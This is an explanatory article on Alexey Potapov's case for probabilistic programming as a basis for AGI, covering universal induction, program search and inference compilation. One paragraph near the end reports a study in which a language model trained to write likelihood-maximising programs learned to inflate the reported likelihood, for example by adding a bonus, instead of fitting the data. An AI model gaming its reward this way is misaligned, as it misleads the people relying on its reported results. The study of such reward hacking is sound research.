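# Alexey Potapov on probabilistic programming as a foundation for AGI

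## Probabilistic programs, universal induction and Potapov's thesis

Probabilistic programming means writing statistical models as computer programs. The programmer describes how some data could have come about, including the steps that depend on chance, and the language supplies a method for inferring the probable causes of observed data. Most users apply it to particular problems in statistics or cognitive science, but from about 2013 to 2018 the computer scientist Alexey Potapov argued that such languages could provide a common basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can handle a wide range of problems rather than only the one their makers designed them for.

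Potapov spent most of his career in St. Petersburg. According to The Org's *Alexey Potapov*, he ran a computer-vision laboratory at the Vavilov State Optical Institute from 2005 to 2014 and was a professor at ITMO University (2010 to 2019) and St. Petersburg State University (2013 to 2018). Most of his work on this subject dates from those years, beginning with *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013), written with Sergey Rodionov. In March 2018 he joined SingularityNET, an AGI organisation that Ben Goertzel founded, and he is now its Chief AGI Officer. His interests have since shifted somewhat; the computer-science bibliography dblp lists a 2025 conference paper by him and Vita Potapova on the role of large language models in AGI.

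### A program with two coins

In a probabilistic programming language (PPL), a program containing random choices defines a probability distribution, and a built-in method draws conclusions from it. Potapov modelled his own interpreter on Church, a PPL that looks like Lisp, with the operator written before its arguments, so that `(+ 1 2)` means 1 + 2. As Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues explained in *Church* (2008), running a Church program once amounts to drawing one sample from its distribution. A second operation, `query`, draws samples only from the outcomes that meet a stated condition. They illustrated it with a pair of coins, roughly like this:

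```
(query
  (define a (flip))
  (define b (flip))
  a
  (or a b))
```

`flip` returns heads (true) or tails (false) with equal probability. The fourth line is the query (whether the first coin is heads), and the fifth is the condition (that at least one coin is heads). Two fair coins have four equally probable outcomes, and the condition rules out only tails-tails. The first coin is heads in two of the three remaining outcomes, so the answer is 2/3.

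The simplest way to get that answer is rejection sampling, which runs the program, checks the condition and, if it fails, discards the run and starts again. With the two coins this keeps 3/4 of the runs, and about two thirds of those have heads on the first coin. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, point out that rejection sampling can be written in Church itself, as a short recursive function that draws a sample, returns it if it passes the test and otherwise calls itself.

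Rejection sampling works for any program that reliably finishes and whose condition has some chance of holding, but the rarer the condition, the more runs it needs. If the condition is that twenty coins all land heads, it needs about a million runs for each sample. Other methods of inference (working out which random choices are probable, given the condition) often do much better, though none does well on every program.

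Church programs, like other Lisp programs, are lists, and they can also build lists. So a Church program can assemble another program at random and run it with the procedure `eval`.

### Weighing every program

Potapov's standard of generality came from a different field. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight, an approach now known as universal induction. Take a universal machine U, meaning one that can run any program, and write l(p) for the length of program p in bits. U is the reference machine: it fixes the language in which programs count as long or short. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is then

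M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output on U begins with x (a program does not count again with unused bits added at its end).

The formula gives the probability M(x) that the machine's output starts with x when its input is fair coin flips instead of a program. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) uses this as the definition of M(x). The flips produce a particular ten-bit program once in 1,024 tries on average, and a particular twenty-bit program less than once in a million.

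The probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x). Programs that fail to reproduce x are excluded, and each remaining program supports its own continuation in proportion to its weight. This method attracts AGI researchers because of a theorem that Potapov (2018) includes in the slides for *Universality and efficient inference*. The theorem applies when a computable source Q generates a sequence of bits. The error at each step is the difference between the probability M gives to the next bit being 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(Q), where K(Q) is the length of the shortest program for Q. Because this sum is finite, the errors shrink toward zero for any computable source.

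Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI uses this prior to weigh every computable environment consistent with its past actions and observations, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present AIXI as combining optimal induction with optimal decision-making.

Nobody can compute M or AIXI exactly. Deciding which programs belong in the sum requires knowing which of them will ever print x, and a program that has run for a year without printing it might do so tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can settle such questions (the halting problem). Running more programs for longer raises an estimate of M(x) towards the true value, but there is no way to tell how far below it the estimate still is.

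Another difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend Solomonoff's rule as the ideal for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, but concede that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, given a suitable description language. They respond by measuring length relative to the information a learner already has. This matters in practice for PPL users because whoever writes the generator of candidate programs also chooses the reference machine.

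### Programs that write programs

The coin-flip reading of M carries over fairly directly to a PPL. A probabilistic program generates a piece of code through random choices and runs it with `eval`, and conditioning keeps only the runs whose output matches the data. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) treats this as a way to get a computer to write programs from examples, and credits the central idea to Yura Perov and Frank Wood.

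A small generator that Potapov used shows the mechanism. Batishcheva and Potapov (2015), in *Genetic Programming on Program Traces as an Inference Engine for Probabilistic Languages*, wrote it to predict number sequences. Each call produces an expression in one variable, x. With probability 0.6 the expression is just x or a digit from 0 to 9, and these two cases are equally likely. Otherwise it is one of the operators +, − and *, picked evenly, applied to two new expressions, each of which comes from a fresh call to the same generator. Multiplying the choices together gives the probability of any expression:

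| Expression | Choices | Probability | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| `1` | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.03 | 5.1 |
| `(* x x)` | 0.4 × 1/3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.012 | 6.4 |
| `(+ (* x x) 1)` | 0.4 × 1/3 × 0.012 × 0.03 | 0.000048 | 14.3 |

Short expressions are more probable because each further operator, variable or digit multiplies the probability by another number below one, even though the generator contains no rule favouring them. The last column converts the probability p into log₂(1/p), the length of a program that would get the same weight in Solomonoff's sum.

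Suppose the data so far are 0 and 1, the values at x = 0 and x = 1. Both `x` and `(* x x)` fit. The first is 25 times as probable, so between these two candidates, 2 is strongly favoured over 4 as the next value. If the next value is 4, `x` is ruled out and `(* x x)` remains. Among the runs that satisfy the condition, the share that produce a given next value estimates the same ratio as M(xy)/M(x), with this generator in place of the universal machine. As in Solomonoff's sum, the probabilities of different programs for the same function add up. `(+ 1 (* x x))` is as probable as `(+ (* x x) 1)`, so counting both doubles the weight of x² + 1. Even so, rejection sampling would need roughly ten thousand runs to find that function once. Batishcheva and Potapov used other search methods, which found it in most runs but not all.

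The generator is far from covering every computable explanation. It only adds, subtracts and multiplies x and whole numbers, so it can only produce polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Such a polynomial has values of the same parity (both odd or both even) at x = 0 and x = 2, so no expression from this generator fits even the first three powers of two, 1, 2 and 4. Batishcheva and Potapov restricted the generator on purpose and remarked that one could easily extend it to sequences in which each term depends on earlier ones.

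A universal generator would also have to produce conditionals, some form of unbounded repetition such as recursion, and data structures that can grow without limit, or else a smaller set of primitives from which a program can build all of these. Unbounded repetition introduces the halting problem in two places.

The first is the generator. In the version above, each expression calls for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 new expressions on average, and because that is below one, the process stops with probability one. If the 0.6 and the 0.4 were swapped, a third of all runs would never stop. The second is the code that the generator writes. Polynomials always finish, but a random program in a universal language may not, and a rejection sampler will wait forever on one that doesn't. The Church paper by Goodman and colleagues leaves the result of a query undefined unless its parts halt with probability one, but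 a search over all programs can't assume that they do. The obvious remedy is to limit the number of steps each candidate can run and treat an overrun as a failed condition. A fixed limit gives up universality because some correct programs are slow, so the limit has to rise as the search goes on.

### One formalism for three functions

By 2015 Potapov saw two main routes to AGI. One was universal induction and AIXI, which are general but far too slow to be practical. The other was the cognitive architecture, a design that combines memory, learning, reasoning and action in one system, usually with restrictions that keep it fast. He and Batishcheva wrote that AGI would need both, and that probabilistic programming might be the framework for joining them.

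Potapov (2016) turned this into a thesis in *A Step from Probabilistic Programming to Cognitive Architectures*. He wrote that any AGI system has to represent knowledge, learn, and reason about what to do. Some architectures do all of this with a single uniform representation, which limits what they can express. Others, such as Goertzel's OpenCog, allow very general representations, but their builders struggle to make the parts work together. Potapov claimed that a PPL avoids this tradeoff because one formalism can serve all three functions and remain Turing-complete, that is, able to express any computation.

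In such a language, the program itself is the knowledge. Learning is inferring whatever the program leaves open, which may be a few numerical parameters or, with a code generator, an entire program. As an example of reasoning, Potapov used the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The program flips a coin for each number to decide whether to include it, on condition that the included numbers add up to the total. A smaller example in the paper picks x at random from 0 to 9 on condition that x + 5 = 10. A basic PPL finds the answer by blind trial, much as a small child might, so Potapov proposed adding stored knowledge about numbers and equations.

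He also insisted on Turing-completeness because a program in a sufficiently powerful PPL can learn other programs in the same language. In his 2018 slides, he contrasts this with graphical models, which are networks of variables with fixed connections. Many successful probabilistic models are of this kind, but the learning of graphical models cannot itself be expressed as a graphical model. A less expressive PPL can use faster inference, though it cannot express AIXI.

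A theorem supports the thesis's claim about expressive power. As Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum state it, the small mathematical language underneath Church can represent any computable probability distribution. But an ordinary programming language is Turing-complete too, and a programmer could write a knowledge base, a learner and a planner in it. A PPL differs in using the same `query` for all three, so the thesis depends largely on how good the inference behind `query` is. Potapov knew this. The 2016 paper reports no experiment, says that AIXI's inefficiency reappears when one writes AIXI in a PPL, and calls the efficiency of inference the real problem. Potapov (2018) was blunter in *OpenCog, DNNs, PPLs*, a mailing-list discussion with Goertzel and others, writing that existing probabilistic programming did not "really solve anything", though it was an appropriate, if insufficient,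 way of framing the AGI problem.

Noah Goodman, the first author of the Church paper, had already brought probabilistic programs to the AGI community at the field's 2011 conference. In the abstract of his talk, *Probabilistic Programs*, Goodman (2011) argued that probabilistic programming was the best way to merge the logical and probabilistic approaches to intelligence. He presented Church, two inference algorithms that work for any Church program, and examples from reasoning about other agents and from concept learning. A common language for systems with human-like intelligence, the conditional query and general-purpose inference therefore all existed before Potapov's first papers on the subject.

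Goodman's abstract presents the universality of Church as a convenience for modelling thought and mentions neither Solomonoff nor AIXI. Potapov held that any route to AGI must be tested against universal induction, and he saw a PPL as a way to approximate it while building a cognitive architecture. In a Church query, a run either meets the condition or fails, so a search has nothing to guide it until it first succeeds. Batishcheva and Potapov let the user supply a score instead, such as the total distance between the predicted and observed numbers, so that a search could distinguish near misses from bad ones.

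## Searching for programs with combinators and evolved traces

Potapov first tried a scored search on a language much smaller than Church. In June 2013, for *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators*, he and Rodionov looked for the shortest programs that print a given string of zeros and ones. They wrote the programs in combinatory logic, which has no variables. A program is a tree of symbols, and running it means rewriting the tree by fixed rules.

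### Two rules and a string of zeros

Two symbols, S and K, are enough to express any computable function. With x, y and z standing for any expressions, their rules are

K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z).

So K throws away its second argument, and S copies its third. The digits 0 and 1 have no rules and stay where they land. In S10(01), x is 1, y is 0 and z is (01), which gives

S10(01) → 1(01)(0(01)).

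No rule applies to the result, and its digits are 101001. Five symbols produced six digits because S duplicated (01).

Potapov and Rodionov searched these expressions with genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidate programs, alters and recombines them, and retains the best. They kept 2,000 candidates, generated 4,000 before each selection, and usually needed no more than 500 iterations. New candidates came from swapping random subtrees between two parents, deleting a subtree or replacing a symbol. In most languages such a swap can leave a variable undefined, but any tree of combinators is a legal expression. The score penalised both length and mismatches with the target string.

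For a short string of zeros, the search reliably found expressions such as S00(S00(000)). The inner part expands to eight zeros and the whole expression to eighteen, and then it stops. The expression is compact but predicts poorly, since the obvious continuation is more zeros. The search found expressions that never stop, such as SSS(SSS)(S(K0)), only with longer targets of up to 80 zeros, and then in only about 27% of runs. It had trouble reaching this expression even though its nine symbols are fewer than the 10 to 12 in the solutions that Potapov and Rodionov list for 28 zeros.

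Extra combinators helped a great deal here. Two of them are B, with the rule B x y z → x (y z), and W, with the rule W x y → x y y. They allow a short endless program:

SWW(B0) → W(B0)(W(B0)) → B0(W(B0))(W(B0)) → 0(W(B0)(W(B0))).

The part after the 0 is the same as the second expression, so each cycle adds another zero. With the standard combinators B, W, I and C available, the search found this program or an equivalent on every run, within a few tens of iterations. For 010101…, the search took 50 to 100 iterations. Adding a combinator Y with built-in repetition (Y x → x (Y x)) instead cut this to one or two, because Y(01) is already the answer.

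The advantage disappeared on a harder string of 25 irregular digits followed by the first 20 of them again. The natural continuation is the missing five digits, 11010. With only S and K, the search always found an exact solution and usually the right continuation. One solution, S00(S10(011001(S101)0)), uses an eleven-digit stretch that happens to occur twice within the irregular part. With I, B, C and W added, success fell to about 60% of runs, although the successful expressions were shorter. Adding Y to S and K was even worse. The population soon filled with very short expressions, such as Y(S0011), that matched the string only roughly.

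The last test used a string beginning 01001000100001, in which the groups of zeros between the ones keep getting longer. Fewer than 20% of runs reproduced it, and the continuations were wrong. One program continued with 0001, although the next group of zeros should have been longer than any before it.

Potapov and Rodionov concluded that nobody can choose the best set of combinators in advance, because it depends on both the task and the search method. Choosing a reference machine is therefore a practical problem too. A richer set shortens many programs, but it also adds symbols for the search to try and more plausible wrong answers. They suggested turning expressions that recur across tasks into new primitives, and left automating this for later work.

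### Evolving runs instead of programs

Combinators make recombination easy, but they are awkward for describing things in the world. Batishcheva and Potapov wanted a genetic search that works on any program in a Church-like language, including the expression generator described earlier. Their solution, published in July 2015, recombines runs of a program without changing its text.

Their interpreter records a program trace, which lists each expression it evaluated in a run, its value, and whether chance played a part. For instance, it might record the value −0.27 for `(gaussian 0 1)`. If the program branches, the trace holds only the branch taken.

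To mutate a trace, the interpreter runs the program again but stays close to the recorded choices. A coin flip changes with a small probability p. A Gaussian value moves by a small random amount, so −0.27 might become −0.26. Parts without randomness keep their old values. If a changed choice leads to a branch the program has not visited before, the interpreter samples the choices there from scratch.

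For crossover, it runs the program once while consulting two parent traces. Where both have a recorded coin flip, it takes one of the two results, and for Gaussian values it takes a randomly weighted average. Where only one parent has been down the current branch, it follows that parent. One cross that Batishcheva and Potapov list is

`(* (+ 4 x) x)` with `(* (* 2 (- 1 x)) 7)`, giving `(* (* 4 x) 7)`.

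Both parents start with multiplication, so the child does too. Inside the first bracket, it takes `*` from the second parent, then 4 and `x` from the first. Its final 7 comes from the second parent.

Every child is a valid output of the program because it comes from an actual run. The interpreter fills in a random choice only when execution reaches it, and always with a value the program could have drawn. A user therefore needs to write only a generator and a score, not special operations for crossing polynomials, sets or drawings. However, this validity doesn't guarantee anything about how generated code behaves when it runs. This crossover also can't move a subtree to a different position, which the combinator search did freely.

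### The problem of the first solution

The standard method in Church was Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which also makes small changes to the random choices in a trace. It accepts or rejects each change so that, over many steps, it visits outcomes in proportion to their probability. It must first find a run that meets the condition, after which it can often produce many more with little computation.

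Batishcheva and Potapov found that Metropolis–Hastings took slightly longer than plain rejection sampling to produce one sample in which 20 coins all landed heads (1 chance in 1,048,576). Neither method uses near misses, such as nineteen heads, to guide its search.

The problem is much easier if the score is the number of heads rather than whether all twenty coins are heads. A search that turns over one randomly chosen coin at a time, and keeps the change only if it adds a head, needs about 60 tries on average from a random start. Many problems have a similarly helpful score, but not all do.

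Two new queries made use of scores. `annealing-query` keeps a single trace, mutates it and accepts the new version with probability

1 / (1 + exp(ΔE / t)),

where ΔE is the increase in error and t is a "temperature" that falls over time. Early on it accepts many changes for the worse, which helps it get out of dead ends, and later it accepts almost none. `evolution-query` keeps a population of traces and uses both mutation and crossover. Batishcheva and Potapov compared the two with `mh-query`, the Metropolis–Hastings query in a web version of Church:

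| Task | Metropolis–Hastings | Annealing | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 4x² + 3x at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 (average error) | 1.71 | 0.217 | 0.035 |
| Fit 0.5x³ − x at six points from 0 to 0.5 (average error) | 0.467 | 0.169 | 0.007 |
| Find x² from six values (success) | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Find x² + 1 from six values (success) | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Find x³ + x + 1 from six values (success) | 0% | 90% | 60% |
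| Subset sums with 20 to 25 numbers (success) | 83% | about 75% | about 75% |

In the subset-sum task, `mh-query` had up to twice as much time as the other queries. A score was also less useful there, because a nearly correct total gives little indication of which numbers to swap. In nearly all their failures, the new queries ended with a total that was off by one.

The comparison is loose, as Batishcheva and Potapov say of the curve-fitting part. They ran `mh-query` in a web browser and the new queries in their own Scheme interpreter. On the sequences, `mh-query` sometimes stopped because it had exhausted the browser's call stack, which is a failure of the software and not necessarily of the algorithm. For curve fitting, they gave `mh-query` a fuzzy equality test and loosened it until the running times roughly matched, so the 1.71 error partly reflects how loose the test had to be. They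 don't report the number of runs, and the tasks are tiny.

A more fundamental difference is that Metropolis–Hastings is meant to sample from a whole distribution, while the new queries search for one good answer. The authors accept that their queries cannot replace `mh-query`, and suggest using them to find its starting point. The results are decent evidence for that suggestion, but weaker evidence for crossover, which clearly beat annealing only on curve fitting, where the unknowns were real numbers. Across all five number sequences, annealing succeeded in 90% of runs on average and evolution in 84%.

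### Paying for improbable choices

An optimizing query has a flaw that ordinary conditioning avoids. Potapov, Batishcheva and Rodionov (2015) demonstrated it in a companion paper, *Optimization Framework with Minimum Description Length Principle for Probabilistic Programming*. Their program picks one of three centres, −7, 2 or 10, and draws a number from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 around it. The task is to infer which centre produced an observed value of 4.

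The sensible answer is 2, and a Church query returns it almost every time. The optimizing query, which minimised the squared distance between the drawn number and 4, chose centres almost at random. It could choose the centre at 10, draw exactly 4 and get a perfect score, because the score did not account for how unlikely that draw was. The same fault lets a query add terms to a polynomial until the curve passes through every noisy point.

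The remedy comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model minimises the total bits needed to describe the model and the data given the model. Potapov, Batishcheva and Rodionov multiplied the probabilities of the random choices in a trace and added the negative logarithm of the result to the user's score. The penalty for drawing a 4, leaving out terms common to all three centres, is about 3 bits from the centre at 2, 26 bits from 10 and 87 bits from −7. With this penalty the query returned 2 every time.

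With the correction, the programmer doesn't have to invent a separate penalty for each problem, but an optimizing query still lacks some of what conditioning provides. It returns only one trace, so it cannot show that two centres are equally likely, or add up the weights of different programs that make the same prediction, as Solomonoff's sum does.

They tested the penalty by counting red blood cells in microscope images. A few lines of code chose how many circles to draw, gave each a random position and radius, and compared the drawing with the image. Annealing failed on an image with many cells because each step tried to alter every circle at once and was very unlikely to improve them all. Genetic search gave acceptable though imperfect results in 5 to 30 seconds on a 2.6 GHz processor, after they adjusted its crossover.

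They then varied the number of circles on four small fragments and compared the total description lengths. The shortest descriptions used 4, 5, 5 and 2 circles, in line with the real number of cells. The margins were small. For one fragment, four circles needed 12,687.3 bits and five needed 12,689.3. Real cells are not quite round, so an extra circle can cover a leftover edge and save almost as many bits as it adds. The penalty worked here, but they tested only four fragments and did not compare the method with an ordinary cell detector, so this is more a demonstration than a benchmark.

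### A plan that keeps changing

In *Real-Time GA-Based Probabilistic Programming in Application to Robot Control*, Potapov, Rodionov and Potapova (2016) applied the approach to NAO, a small humanoid robot. The program generated a random list of actions (walk, turn, wait, change posture) with random parameters, and a simple simulation estimated where the robot would end up. The score was the remaining distance to the target plus a penalty for effort. The researchers let the genetic search continue while the robot moved, since a population of plans can adapt when the score changes.

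In one simulated test, the target started a metre away, behind an obstacle, and moved off at 10 cm per second. The search had an almost exact plan after half a second, and after six seconds its plan still matched the target, which was then 1.6 metres away. When an obstacle disappeared after half a second, the plan straightened out, but when it disappeared after three seconds, the plan kept its needless detour because the candidates had become too similar to produce a straight route.

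The physical robot, following a fixed plan, missed its target by 0.1 metres, mainly because standing up had turned it slightly. With continued planning, it could correct such errors and find a way round an obstacle that suddenly appeared. In one such run, it finished about 2 cm from the target by its own estimate of its position. The paper describes individual runs and gives no success rate, so it's hard to say how reliable the method was.

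To make the search fast enough, they also gave up part of the original idea. The "probabilistic program" was an ordinary compiled C++ function that got its random numbers from the optimizer. This was practical, but the optimizer could no longer inspect the program's code, and the effort penalty was again written by hand.

### Other ways to search for programs

Other researchers got better results with Markov chain sampling, the family of methods that includes Metropolis–Hastings. In *Learning Probabilistic Programs*, Perov and Wood (2014) tried to learn programs that generate random numbers with a given distribution. They used samplers written by people to estimate which code fragments were likely, always leaving out the sampler they wanted to find. They ran each candidate program many times and weighted it by how closely its outputs matched the target distribution.

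Perov and Wood's best result was an exact program, different from the textbook one, for a coin that gives 1 with probability p. It drew a number uniformly between p − 1 and p and, in effect, returned 1 if that number was positive. The interval has length one and a share p of it lies above zero, so the probability of returning 1 is exactly p. The programs for other distributions were less accurate, and the one for a beta distribution was a poor match. Perov and Wood also acknowledged that with limited time their sampler was acting more or less as a stochastic search.

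Perov and Wood compared their method with genetic programming on three distributions in a 2016 follow-up, *Automatic Sampler Discovery via Probabilistic Programming and Approximate Bayesian Computation*, and found similar performance. They proposed trying an evolutionary engine like Batishcheva and Potapov's inside a PPL. Together, these results suggest that `mh-query` did poorly less because of Markov chains than because of a condition that gave no credit for near misses, though the tasks and software differ too much to be sure. Narrowing the problem also helped. The tool in *Efficient Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs* used Markov chain search to complete users' partly written programs. An approximate likelihood made scoring a candidate about 1,000 times faster, and the tool produced 16 realistic programs.

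Researchers were still working on evolutionary synthesis of probabilistic programs in 2025, with more modest aims than Potapov's. *Evolutionary Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs* (Doz, Randone and colleagues, 2025) used a grammar to evolve models from data and let users supply part of a program as prior knowledge. *Sound Interval-Based Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs* (Espada and Fonseca, 2025) dealt with candidate programs that almost always run but occasionally fail. For example, a program that draws a standard deviation from a Gaussian centred on 10 might get a negative number once in about 10²³ runs. Espada and Fonseca's method tracks the range of every value and generates only valid programs, which they say makes genetic programming practical where it had struggled. They tested it on a language with four distributions and addition, but no branches or loops.

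By 2026 much of the field had moved to neural networks that learn to write such programs by trial and error. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, found a problem related to the three-centres problem. They rewarded a language model for programs that gave the data a high likelihood. Within the first few training steps, it was writing programs that inflated the reported likelihood, for instance by adding a bonus to it, without fitting the data any better. A description-length penalty would not be enough to fix this, because the reported likelihood itself is false. They instead restricted the programming language so that a program can only report the likelihood of a proper probability distribution.

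Older kinds of search remain competitive when data are scarce and the language is narrow. In *Stochastic Summaries*, Stanek and Murali (2026) used a Metropolis-style search to learn programs that generate tree-shaped data. They allowed only programs whose random choices are bounded by the size of the output, which let them compute likelihoods exactly. Given 10 to 300 example database queries, the search learned programs that wrote valid queries 40–48% of the time, while neural networks trained on the same examples did so at most 21% of the time. The programs did badly on rules linking distant parts of a query. A network trained on the full set of more than 100,000 examples learned those rules, so Stanek and Murali attribute the failures to their restricted class of programs rather than to the data.

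## Making general inference faster through specialization

The searches described so far start from scratch on every problem, so a genetic search that has fitted a thousand polynomials is no faster at fitting the next one. Potapov's main remedy was program specialization, which turns a general program into a faster one by fixing some of its inputs in advance.

### Doing part of the work in advance

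When a program f has two inputs, a and b, and a will stay the same for a long time, a specializer can take f and a and produce a program g such that g(b) = f(a, b) for every b. *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2014) gives the example of raising x to the power n. The general program multiplies by x in a loop and counts the rounds. With n fixed at 2, only x · x remains. With n fixed at 5, a good specializer could produce a program that computes y = x · x and then y · y · x, which takes three multiplications.

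An interpreter also has two inputs, a program and the data to run it on. To evaluate `(+ (* x x) 1)` at x = 3, it has to read the expression and look up what each symbol means, and it repeats this work at x = 4. Specializing the interpreter to this expression leaves only the arithmetic, which is roughly what a compiler would produce. The specializer is itself a program with two inputs, so specializing it to the interpreter produces a compiler.

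How much time this saves varies greatly. In *Programming languages and artificial general intelligence*, Khudobakhshov, Pitko and Zotov discuss a general game player, a program that receives the rules of a game seconds before it plays. Specializing the player to those rules would remove the need to interpret them at every move. But they warn that the usual techniques often give only a linear speedup and supply no heuristics for search. Even a tenfold speedup helps little when a program has a trillion candidates to try.

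Specialization can bring larger gains in some areas. Pettorossi, Proietti and Renault (2018) sometimes obtained exponential speedups in *Derivation of Efficient Logic Programs by Specialization and Reduction of Nondeterminism*, because their specialized programs did in one branch what the originals did in several. Their examples were text matching and parsing, which are far narrower than universal induction.

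### From universal search to ordinary learning

Potapov and Rodionov applied specialization to induction. They considered collections of strings that share a pattern, such as 00010001, 00100010 and 11111111. One program S captures the pattern, and each string x has its own short input y, with S(y) = x. In this example, S outputs its input twice, and the inputs are 0001, 0010 and 1111.

Given a new string x, a general procedure MSearch(S, x) can try one input after another until S prints x. The number of possible inputs grows from 16 at four bits to about a trillion at forty. Specializing MSearch to S gives a program S′ with S′(x) = MSearch(S, x), and therefore S(S′(x)) = x. So S′ inverts S, returning the shortest input if several would work. For the doubled strings, S′ only has to delete half of x.

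In his 2018 slides, Potapov used this idea to connect universal induction with ordinary machine learning. Universal induction specialized to a language that is not Turing-complete becomes a narrow machine-learning method. For example, if the language can describe only straight lines with Gaussian noise, and every line takes the same number of bits to encode, then the shortest description of the data uses the least-squares line, which a formula gives without any search.

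Similarly, sampling specialized to one generative model (a description of how data could have been produced) becomes a direct predictor. In the earlier program with centres at −7, 2 and 10, a sampler has to draw numbers until some land near the observed value. A direct predictor compares the value with the midpoints between centres, −2.5 and 6. If the observed value is 4, it lies between the midpoints, so the most probable centre is 2.

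A person can work out these shortcuts by hand, but Potapov and Rodionov had no automatic specializer that could. They instead searched for S and S′ together, using combinators and genetic programming as in their 2013 paper, and compared this with a search for S and a separate input for every string:

| Strings | Separate inputs | S and S′ together |
|---|---|---|
| 11100101, ten times | Poor solution | Best solution |
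| 16 random strings starting with 0 | No exact solution | Best solution |
| Doubled strings, such as 00010001 | Good solution in 25% of runs | Good solution in 25% of runs |
| Mirrored digits, such as 159951 | Failed | Best solution |

On the first task, the search with separate inputs stopped at S = 1110 and y = 0101. Moving another digit from y into S would have shortened the total, but only if all ten inputs changed at once, whereas with S′ a single change is enough. The joint search still failed on many simple patterns, particularly in strings of varying length, such as 00, 11, 000, 111 and 0000. The experiments support learning one shared inverse for many similar problems, but they don't show that anyone can derive one automatically from a general search procedure.

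### The argument against a fixed interpreter

By 2016 Potapov doubted that anyone could solve the problem by building a good specializer into a PPL. He argued that no simple inference method is both general and efficient in practice. A specializer for arbitrary programs would have to be an expert in program analysis and keep learning new ways to do it. A static interpreter that already had this expertise would be a mature AGI. He concluded that an AGI system should instead be able to become such an expert.

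The conclusion also requires the premise that nobody can write a mature AGI by hand. Without it, one could answer that the interpreter would be an AGI, and that building one was the aim. Few researchers would dispute this premise, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that no simple method is both general and efficient.

That claim is almost certainly true if "general" means fast on every program. The subset-sum problem is NP-complete, so an interpreter that solved every case of it quickly would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false. But a mature AGI couldn't do that either, so the comparison makes sense only if "general" means fast on most problems that people care about. Potapov's premise that this requires a complicated method is plausible, but nobody has proved it. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) constructs an efficient universal predictor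 for every sequence that a randomized program can generate efficiently. The result depends on an assumption about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, a measure based on the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit.

His argument doesn't rule out an interpreter that learns, and he didn't intend it to. The code could be short and fixed, as long as the interpreter stored what it learned and used it in later inference. Neural networks already work much like this, since a fairly short training procedure adjusts the many numbers that hold the expertise.

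### Training a network to guess the random choices

In *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, published the same year, Le, Baydin and Wood (2016) trained an expert of this kind for one probabilistic program at a time. They ran the program forwards millions of times, recorded its random choices and its output, and trained a neural network to predict the choices from the output. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the network can help with inference for any number of new observations.

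The network's predictions only guide the sampler. At each random choice, the network computes probabilities from the observed data and the choices so far. The sampler uses these probabilities to choose, then corrects for them by weighting the run. Suppose the original program picks the letter A with probability 0.1, and the network assigns it probability 0.5. If a run picks A, the sampler multiplies the run's weight by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weight also reflects how well the run fits the data. Poor predictions waste runs, but with enough runs the answer is still right, provided the network never assigns zero probability to a choice that could be correct.

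Le and colleagues tested the method on captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They wrote programs that draw captchas in seven styles and trained networks on about 16 million runs. The networks solved 91.0% to 99.9% of newly generated images, depending on the style, in less than a tenth of a second each. An older method that repeated inference for every image took minutes.

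Real captchas from Wikipedia and Facebook were much harder. Success rates were below 10% at first, and rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook after several rounds of adjusting the programs' font sizes and noise. The networks had specialized in the programs, including the ways the programs' captchas differed from the real ones.

The idea applies beyond PPLs. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) points out that a network trained on artificial data learns approximate inference for the program that generated the data. Harvey, Munk and colleagues, in *Attention for Inference Compilation*, later improved on the original network design.

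### A trained crossover

Potapov and Rodionov saw inference compilation as a loose form of the specialization they had described in 2014. Le and colleagues apparently did not know of that work. Potapov and Rodionov doubted that a network could replace search entirely when the language is universal, because it would have to produce a good program for any output immediately. They proposed keeping the search and training a network to do only one of its steps.

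Potapov and Rodionov (2018) tested this with a genetic algorithm in *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization*, first presented at the 2017 AGI conference. They replaced the usual crossover, which mixes two parents without regard to the problem, with a neural network. The network took both parents and the problem's parameters and produced a child. They trained it on random problems with known solutions, using parents near the solution and penalising the distance between the child and the solution. They then used it in a small genetic algorithm with, for example, 10 survivors and 20 children per generation. For comparison, they trained a second network to give the solution directly, with no search.

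The first task was to minimise ax² + bx in each of five dimensions, where the answer is −b/(2a). Across 1,000 problems, the direct network gave good but imperfect answers. The algorithm with trained crossover was faster and more precise than an ordinary genetic algorithm. The second task was to solve systems of five linear equations, and the direct network did badly. Trained crossover needed only a few generations, far fewer than the ordinary algorithm, but its final answers were slightly less precise.

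The third task needed no search. The direct network received 20 labelled points and produced a classifier that was right 98.45% of the time, compared with 98.37% for a standard software library. The best degree of specialization thus depended on the task, as Potapov and Rodionov had argued.

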